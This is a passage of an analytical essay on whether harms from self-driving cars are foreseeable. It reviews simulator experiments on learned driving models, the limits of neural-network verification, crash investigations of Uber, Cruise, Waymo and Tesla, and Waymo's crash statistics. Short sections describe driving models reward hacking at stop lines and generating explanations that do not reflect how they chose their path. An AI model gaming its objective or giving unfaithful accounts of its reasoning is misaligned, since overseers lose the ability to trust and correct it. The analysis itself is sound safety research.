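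Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer RSS as an alternative to using mileage to prove that a car makes safe decisions. To limit sensing errors, they propose using at least two independent systems to detect every object, and they claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensors. That figure depends on the systems making unrelated mistakes, which engineers would have to check in fog, low sun and heavy rain, where several sensors may fail together. The RSS formula also needs a value for how hard the car in front might brake, and engineers can only get a realistic one by measuring cars on real roads.

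## Experiments on learned driving software

A robotaxi's neural networks can surprise their engineers without having a will. Training sets millions of numbers inside them that no person wrote, which Porter counts as independence from explicit instruction. This independence might make harms as hard to foresee as free will was supposed to. Researchers can test whether it does, and published several relevant experiments in 2025 and 2026.

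### Why the code does not reveal the behaviour

The program that runs a neural network is short and easy to read. It multiplies the input numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the results and repeats this layer by layer. In a common design, each unit, or neuron, passes on its sum if positive and zero otherwise. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, and a single weight means almost nothing by itself.

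*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. Since every neuron is either on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and each gives a different formula for the output. An engineer can calculate what the network does for any one input but can't list what it does for all of them.

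Such a network is deterministic, so the same input gives the same output. Unexpected outputs come from inputs nobody has tried. A colour image only 52 pixels square contains 8,112 values. If each value has 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has more than 19,000 digits. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of these, so they rely on the network to treat similar scenes similarly.

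Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that an engineer may be unable to know in advance what a learning car will do in a particular scene. She adds that a completely novel event could make the car behave in ways no one could foresee. This is convincing about particular actions, but engineers may still foresee the kind of harm. How far they can do so depends on why the car behaves unexpectedly. It may meet a situation unlike its training data, its objective may reward the wrong thing, or other road users may react to it in ways that training did not cover.

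### Familiar streets with one thing changed

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the model's steering and braking determined its next sensor inputs. The researchers built 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same road and traffic, but one contained an ordinary CARLA scenario and the other a change absent from the models' training, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

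The change reduced the models' success rate by 22.8% on average. SimLingo, a model that also produces language, succeeded on 79.3% of the ordinary routes and 55.0% of the altered ones. A rule-based program fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, but the comparison is unfair because the simulator gave it the exact position of every object and the researchers had extended its rules to handle the new scenarios.

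The models did worst when they had to do something unusual, such as stop and wait because the whole road was blocked. In one scenario, a large wall stood across the road, usually carrying a full-size photograph of a street. The four strongest models had scored about 100 out of 100 on the matching ordinary routes, but all scored zero here. SimLingo at one point planned a path along the road in the photograph. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, although it had lidar, which detects a surface regardless of what is pictured on it.

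Some models failed when researchers made small changes to roadworks. The score of PlanT 2.0, which also receives exact object positions, fell from 100 to zero when they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when they removed the sign instead. Each model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a familiar cue rather than to an obstruction.

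Other changes had little effect on performance. When the models only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, their combined score fell by an average of 7.2%. Snow, stickers and other alterations to stop signs made no difference to three of the four strongest models. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs but committed more stopping offences because it stopped too far from the line. The models were also fairly good at ignoring things that didn't matter, such as a crowd standing on the pavement.

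An engineer could have predicted the kind of harm in most of these failures, since blocked roads and roadworks are well-known driving hazards. She would have been much less likely to predict that a car would handle roadworks with cones but fail once the cones were removed. When software is trained on data, the trigger of a failure is therefore harder to predict than the harm, but some protections don't require knowing the trigger. For example, a separate emergency brake that responded to any large object in the lidar data might have stopped TransFuser++ before the wall.

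These results come from a simulator with imperfect graphics, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. They describe robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. The models are also research systems, so their failure rates are not estimates for any commercial robotaxi.

### New cities and bad weather

Moving a model to another city changes many things at once. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a test of SparseDrive, a learned driving model, on recordings from Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. The researchers trained it only on Boston data, then measured how far its planned paths were from the human driver's and how often those paths would have led to a collision. They also tried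 a version that adjusts itself while running in Singapore.

| Place | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate | Collision rate with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | Not applicable |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The collision rate rose at least tenfold in every district, which supports the common practice of restricting a car to areas where engineers have tested it. Within Singapore, the rate in Holland Village was five times the rate in Queenstown, although the distance from the human path was only slightly greater. A company that tested in Queenstown alone would have badly underestimated the risk a few miles away. The model never controlled a car in this test, so the figures don't show whether it would have recovered from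 its mistakes.

Better training can reduce the loss. *RoCA* (2025) reports a similar transfer from Boston to Singapore, in which adding a statistical module cut a planner's collision rate by more than half, to 0.211%, without any adaptation to the new city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) says the British company Wayve has shown that large models can drive in new cities without further training if the cities are similar enough to the training data, but its approach still needs recordings of local driving where traffic patterns are distinctly different.

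Weather is harder to study because researchers have to wait for it. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) used more than 48 hours of real driving, collected over months in conditions that included sun glare, wet roads and mud on the windscreen. The researchers drove the full test route three times in each condition. That can reveal a major weakness but not a rare one, since even a model that failed half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of completing all three runs.

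### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

Many driving models learn by reinforcement, so engineers have to express good driving as a number. Suppose they give a car one point for each metre it travels and subtract 1,000 points for a collision. Pushing through a narrow gap saves 20 seconds, which earns 200 points at 10 metres per second. If nothing else counts, training will favour the gap whenever the chance of a collision is below 200/1,000, or 20%, even though the engineers never intended to accept such a risk.

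Researchers call this kind of result reward hacking, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that even well-considered objectives often produce it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), researchers trained driving models on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. The models exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and ignored stop signs, but they almost always turned from the correct lane and got through the test intersections without collisions.

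In one respect, engineers can anticipate a bad objective more easily than an unfamiliar scene, because they wrote the objective and can read it. They can do the calculation about the narrow gap before training begins. Roff makes a related moral point, that we should question the engineers who chose a car's objectives instead of asking what the car ought to do in a dilemma.

### Other people on the road

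The Tartu models learned through self-play, training in traffic made up of copies of themselves. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that this method is attractive because the traffic improves along with the model, so training becomes harder without anyone designing new exercises.

Self-play can teach things that recordings of human driving leave out. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a model approaching a car that is slowing down. The version trained to copy human drivers kept going and hit the car from behind, while the self-play version slowed down and then steered around it. The paper's explanation is that human recordings contain few of the dangerous moments just before such a stop, whereas a model in self-play encounters them constantly. This is only one example, but self-play performance also improved steadily as the researchers increased the amount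 of training.

Training a driving model alongside copies of itself has a weakness, because the copies are unusually good at accommodating it. The Tartu models came to rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that cars trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Models that learn from human driving also have trouble with uncooperative traffic. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two well-known models scored above 0.8 out of 1 in ordinary simulated traffic, but notably lower when the surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially.

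### Which surprises more testing removes

More testing helps most with unfamiliar situations. When a test shows that a car doesn't stop for a blocked road, engineers can add blocked roads to the training data and check the result. Further testing helps less and less because the remaining situations are rare, and Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that testing can never cover them all.

More testing will not reveal a bad objective if engineers score the car with the same formula they used to train it. The reckless car in the narrow gap will score highly even over a million miles. A different measure, such as a count of near misses, could expose the fault in an afternoon. The engineers then have to rewrite the objective.

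Interaction with other road users is the hardest thing to test before release. In many simulations, the other road users only replay recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025), a test set of 800 traffic scenarios from 15 real intersections, works this way. A simulated cyclist rides on as recorded even if the car cuts in front of her, so engineers cannot learn how she would react, however often they repeat the test. Simulated people who do react are only as realistic as the model used to generate their behavior. Real people may also change their habits once the cars are common, for example by stepping out more boldly in front of cars that always brake. Engineers can learn about such changes only by observing the cars in use.

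### Asking the car for its reasons

Some new driving models write a sentence about what they will do, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they plan a path. If these sentences reliably gave the reasons for the path, engineers could read them and spot bad reasons before they caused harm. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, cautions that some designs generate both the text and the path from the same visual information, without the path depending on the text. The sentence may then sound plausible without reflecting how the model chose the path.

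In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning that four driving models put into words affects the paths they plan. They changed the meaning of a model's sentence, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how much further the planned path moved than it did after a harmless rewording. Reversing the decision moved the path of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 by 0.64 metres on average, compared with 3.28 metres when they blanked out the cameras. The 0.64 metres was the largest effect of any change in meaning. For another model, ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than rewording it.

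The researchers also checked whether unedited sentences matched the paths. When a model called AutoVLA generated a sentence about going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. For Alpamayo-1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, no better than chance. The test may undercount matches because it judged direction by where the path ended. If a car nudged left around a truck on a road bending right, an accurate sentence about going left could count as a mismatch.

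AutoVLA's sentences usually matched the car's path, but changing their meaning had little effect on that path. An engineer can still use the sentences to predict the path, even if they don't determine it. However, the match may break down in an unfamiliar scene, when she most needs the warning.

A model that explains traffic well does not necessarily drive well. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models 7,285 questions about cause and effect, including whether a car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. The models' accuracy on the questions barely correlated with the size of the errors in their planned paths (−0.1). Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a company shouldn't accept good answers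 as evidence of good driving.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification tries to prove a property of a network's behaviour for every input in a defined range, whereas testing checks only a sample. For example, a tool might try to prove that a network will give an image the same label as long as no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its full range. The tool calculates limits on each layer's output. If the limits are too loose to prove or disprove the claim, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It either finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

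Ladner and colleagues report on the 2026 competition between such tools. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is impressive, but the problems were narrow:

| Network | Size | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | About 13,000 adjustable values | Whether the advice is right for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
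| Small image classifiers of a modern type (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | Whether the label survives pixel changes of 1/255 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Whether the label of a given image survives small pixel changes |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Whether the label survives camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| A large image classifier | 138 million | Whether the label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

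The models that Chembu and colleagues tested have about eight billion adjustable values, nearly sixty times as many as the largest network in the competition. Their size is one obstacle to verification. Another is that networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. In one set of image classifiers, a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the tools could certify 66.0%. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tools could certify 35.5%.

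A proof of this kind may cover little. One of the traffic-sign networks recognised 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had kept only the types of sign that both countries share. A proof about tiny changes to a German image would not have revealed this gap.

The proofs are most useful for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. The aircraft networks take in quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can state exactly what safe advice would be and check that the network gives it across a whole range of inputs. A car could use a similarly small network, or a hand-written monitor, to limit what a larger model can do. To prove that the larger model never misses a pedestrian, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image that contains one. The difficulty of writing that description is a direct example of the semantic gap.

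## Crash investigations: what could have been foreseen

Crash investigators work back from a crash to the decisions behind it. Company records can show what engineers knew beforehand, which no simulation can reveal. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and can recommend changes but not require them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can require recalls.

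Four American cases are documented well enough to compare. The useful facts in each are how much of the driving was automated, what the system did from moment to moment, whether the hazard was of a known kind, what could have controlled it, and who knew about it.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an operator in the driver's seat supervised. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, calls it a Level 2 vehicle in theory, because the operator had to watch the road. SAE's rules, however, classify a prototype by the level its designers are aiming for, even with a test driver on board. Under either classification, the operator was the main protection against the software's mistakes.

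Investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data for NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
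| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily across the road. A much simpler program that ignored the labels and extended her recorded movement in a straight line would probably have predicted the collision several seconds earlier. The software also had no provision for pedestrians who intended to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it classified someone as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement, and it never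 classified Herzberg as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than using the maximum braking to soften the impact. It did this in Herzberg's case, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

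Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little on its own. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. If the car had started braking immediately, but the limit on how quickly braking could increase had stayed at 5 m/s³, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³. Together, these changes would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 mph, but to avoid hitting her, the car would have had to predict her path sooner.

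Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, the same trade-off that Menon and Alexander describe. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be reasonable in a system under development, but objected that Uber had also weakened or removed the other protections.

Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also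 replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The operator could have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

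Uber knew about both hazards. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The company trained operators with motorised dummies that imitated such pedestrians, yet its engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them, but its supervisors still rarely checked the video from inside the cars. In autumn 2017, the company stopped putting a second operator in each car.

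NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Engineers expect a system under development to misclassify objects, even though nobody could easily have predicted the exact sequence of labels in the table. NTSB's main criticism was that Uber had not protected people from such errors. The rules that discarded Herzberg's tracking history and delayed the braking were design decisions, so engineers could have examined their consequences before the car went on the road.

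### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her in front of an empty Level 4 robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Koopman (2024) based a detailed study on their two reports. Many other accounts are less reliable. Luu read five news stories about the review and concluded in *Cruise report* that four were probably written by people who had not read it.

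The robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted that first collision. The robotaxi slowed only marginally before hitting her, and Smart Cities Dive reports that it hit her at 18.6 mph.

The car's response to the collision is harder to excuse. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's location wrong. It treated the collision as a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was.

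Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition. Here the car had already stopped, and pulling over caused further injury. A single software error, treating the way as clear when someone was in it, was enough to make this safety manoeuvre dangerous.

People getting trapped under vehicles was already a known kind of hazard. A human driver who felt an impact and could no longer see the pedestrian would normally get out and look, and Exponent judged that a human would have done better than the robotaxi. Cruise could have required its cars to stay still after any contact with a person until a remote assistant had located that person. It recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded to a collision. Koopman criticises the original design for automating actions too aggressively after a crash.

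It is less clear than in Tempe whether anyone at Cruise had considered this hazard beforehand. After the crash, staff knew about the dragging but regulators did not. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to a Cruise statement, the department said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Electrek's *Here’s what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel found Cruise had tried to show regulators a full 45-second video, but that they had received only part of it because of internet problems. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

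This concealment did not affect the woman's injuries, but it could have led to other injuries. Until regulators and other companies learn that a car may drive off with somebody underneath it, they cannot check whether their rules and designs prevent this.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In autumn 2025, school districts in Austin and Atlanta reported that Waymo's Level 4 robotaxis were passing such buses. In one Austin case, a robotaxi stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was still crossing the street.

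The danger of passing a stopped school bus was well known. In its 2019 report on Tempe, NTSB gave a stopped school bus as an example of the events that Uber's operators could flag for engineers. Waymo's cars also detected something about the buses, because many of the cars slowed or stopped. Waymo explained in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that the cars then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

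*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. Those dates suggest that an update introduced the fault, or at least made it worse. If so, Waymo's earlier record with school buses would have been a poor guide to the new version's behavior. Engineers could have guarded against this by repeating school-bus tests before every release, including a test of whether the car waits for the bus's signals to stop.

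Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November and said they now performed better than human drivers around buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month after the update. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that on 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Doing so would have narrowed the operational design domain, and it would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. Four days later, NHTSA official Topka asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would comply.

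At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, during the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car had stopped for the bus and the system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out.

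School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) has a misleading headline, because NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The human assistant gave the car a wrong answer, but engineers had also designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past children. Because a mistaken "no" could have killed someone, while a mistaken "yes" would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute, engineers could require a second opinion before the car moves, or make it wait for as long as its own cameras show flashing lights.

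Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Austin's district has recorded thousands of such violations, and officials say human drivers committed the vast majority. These figures confirm that the hazard was common, but they don't show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people, since that depends on how often each meets a stopped bus.

The most recent investigation makes the recall look less successful. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

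The NTSB's final report may explain more. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months. Whatever the cause, Waymo's engineers had foreseen the harm by the time the company issued the recall, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain the later violations. They believed they had fixed the problem, but the fix was incomplete.

### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. At about 62 mph, the car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction, left the road and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

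McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed but left it steering. At the time, Autopilot did not stop for stop signs or red lights. Tesla relied on drivers to do so, and McGee accepted that he should have been watching the road.

Tesla had good reason to expect that some drivers would not pay attention while using Autopilot. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on the automation had contributed to the crash. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers find better ways of detecting whether a driver was paying attention, and prevent drivers from using such systems on roads the systems were not designed for. The NTSB later reached a similar finding about a Tesla crash in Culver City, California, in January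 2018.

Both recommendations apply closely to the Key Largo crash. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use automatic steering on limited-access highways, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. If the software had blocked Autopilot on a road ending in a T-junction, McGee would have had to steer himself. He might still have reached for the phone, but drivers are more reluctant to look away when nothing else is steering. A camera tracking his eyes could have triggered a warning within seconds.

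Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla argued that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash with the driver's foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal.

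The verdict is weaker evidence about engineering than NTSB's findings are. Jurors decide what is more likely than not from the evidence two opposing sides choose to present, and they do not publish their reasoning. They also knew that a young woman had died. The 2017 recommendations are better evidence of foresight because NTSB wrote them two years before the crash.

### Katy, 2026

A more recent Tesla crash shows that early accounts can be misleading. In June 2026, a Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, broke through the wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Level 2 system. The NTSB reported in July that he had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame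 in crash* (2026).

Anyone compiling a list of fatal crashes from police statements would therefore have counted this one against the software. NTSB's finding also makes the crash harder to compare with Key Largo. Both drivers were pressing the accelerator, but McGee was relying on Autopilot to steer while he looked for his phone. The Katy finding doesn't clear the software in other crashes. NHTSA is separately investigating crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other conditions with poor visibility. That investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas.

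Early accounts can also get the technical details wrong. Chesterman, relying on the NTSB's preliminary report on the Tempe crash, wrote that the system had determined that emergency braking was needed but that this braking "had been disabled". The final report distinguishes between Volvo's braking system, which Uber had switched off, and Uber's own software, which could brake but not in that situation. These were separate decisions, each with its own alternatives, which matters when judging what the engineers should have foreseen.

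### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more probable, given the background, than those who were not told.

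The bias affects judgements of negligence too. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter in case of a flood. About a quarter of those who judged in advance thought it should. When others were told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, more than half thought it should have.

The same thing could happen with the crashes. In Uber's simulation, its revised software started braking more than four seconds before the car reached Herzberg. But the engineers had revised the software after studying her death, so the result shows that they fixed a known problem, not that they would have thought of it in 2017. The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the harm, such as a training exercise, an earlier crash or a letter from a school district. It also helps to describe the hazard in terms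 an engineer could have used at the time. "A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk" is fair, but "a woman with a bicycle whose label changes repeatedly" assumes knowledge of the crash.

Investigated crashes are also not a representative sample. NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). An Atlanta television station had broadcast a video of one of the cars, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Austin school district could document its cases because its buses carried cameras. A district without cameras might have had just as many violations and no record of them. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision, so a system that relied on crash reports could have missed them all.

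Investigators also depend on companies for much of their data, which caused problems in the Cruise case. Most importantly, they seldom see successes, because when engineers anticipate a hazard and control it, there is usually no crash to investigate. Four well-documented failures can therefore show how foresight fails, but not how often.

### Sorting the failures

Most of the crashes involved more than one failure, and failures in the same crash can belong in different categories.

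| Failure | Evidence from before the harm | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks | Uber trained its operators to expect them | Foreseen but left uncontrolled |
| Uber's operator watched her phone | Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy | Foreseen but left uncontrolled |
| Tesla's driver stopped watching on an unsuitable road | NTSB's findings and recommendations of 2017 | Foreseen but left uncontrolled |
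| Waymo's cars kept passing buses after the update | The district's reports and Waymo's own recall | Foreseen but inadequately controlled |
| Uber's software discarded an object's history when its label changed | Engineers knew that labels could change | Foreseeable but missed |
| Waymo's cars set off again before a bus had finished loading | Traffic law requires drivers to wait | Foreseeable but missed |
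| Cruise's car moved with a person underneath | People had been trapped under vehicles before | Foreseeable but missed |
| A human-driven car threw a woman in front of Cruise's car | None specific to this sequence | Closest to unforeseeable |

Whether a failure counts as "foreseen" or "missed" depends on what people inside the company knew, and outsiders rarely have a complete record of that. For example, an old email showing that someone at Cruise knew of the danger could move its failure up the table. The distinction also matters morally, because a company that knew about a danger and did nothing about it is more to blame than one that overlooked it.

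Even the last row is not a clear example of unforeseeable harm, because drivers know that a crash in one lane can spill into another. Engineers would probably not list a pedestrian being thrown in from the next lane, and Exponent thought the car could not have predicted it. But the robotaxi was tracking the woman while she was in the road beside it, and a cautious rule would have slowed it for that reason alone. Slowing might have reduced her injuries without preventing the collision.

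None of the eight failures required a car to have goals of its own. The driving systems and the people around them went wrong in ways that engineers could have studied with existing methods. This counts against using these crashes as evidence for the incompatibility claim, though future failures may not all be this ordinary.

Engineers also foresee some harms that they reduce but do not eliminate. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that she had run out from behind a tall SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her. If those figures are right, braking removed almost nine-tenths of the car's kinetic energy. NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street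 beside a school when children were arriving. Everyone involved knew that a child might run out, but whether 17 mph was slow enough remains in dispute.

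## Fleet records: knowing the rate without knowing the crash

Investigators learn a great deal about one crash but little about the trips on which nothing went wrong. A company with thousands of cars can count both, so its engineers can estimate how many crashes to expect. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles. In an earlier update, it put the fleet's driving at more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, and if nothing else changes, its cars will be in about 140 injury crashes over the next year, though chance alone could probably move the total to anywhere between about 115 and 165. The engineers can't predict who will be hurt or where, and many of the crashes will be another driver's fault.

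### Waymo's record

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below follow from the differences and percentages the company publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for any error in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
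|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

The first row has the widest interval because it rests on three crashes.

Waymo also sorts the crashes by type, so engineers can forecast kinds of harm as well as totals. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The gap was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, of which human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo had 88. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

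The newest peer-reviewed comparison covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76 to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

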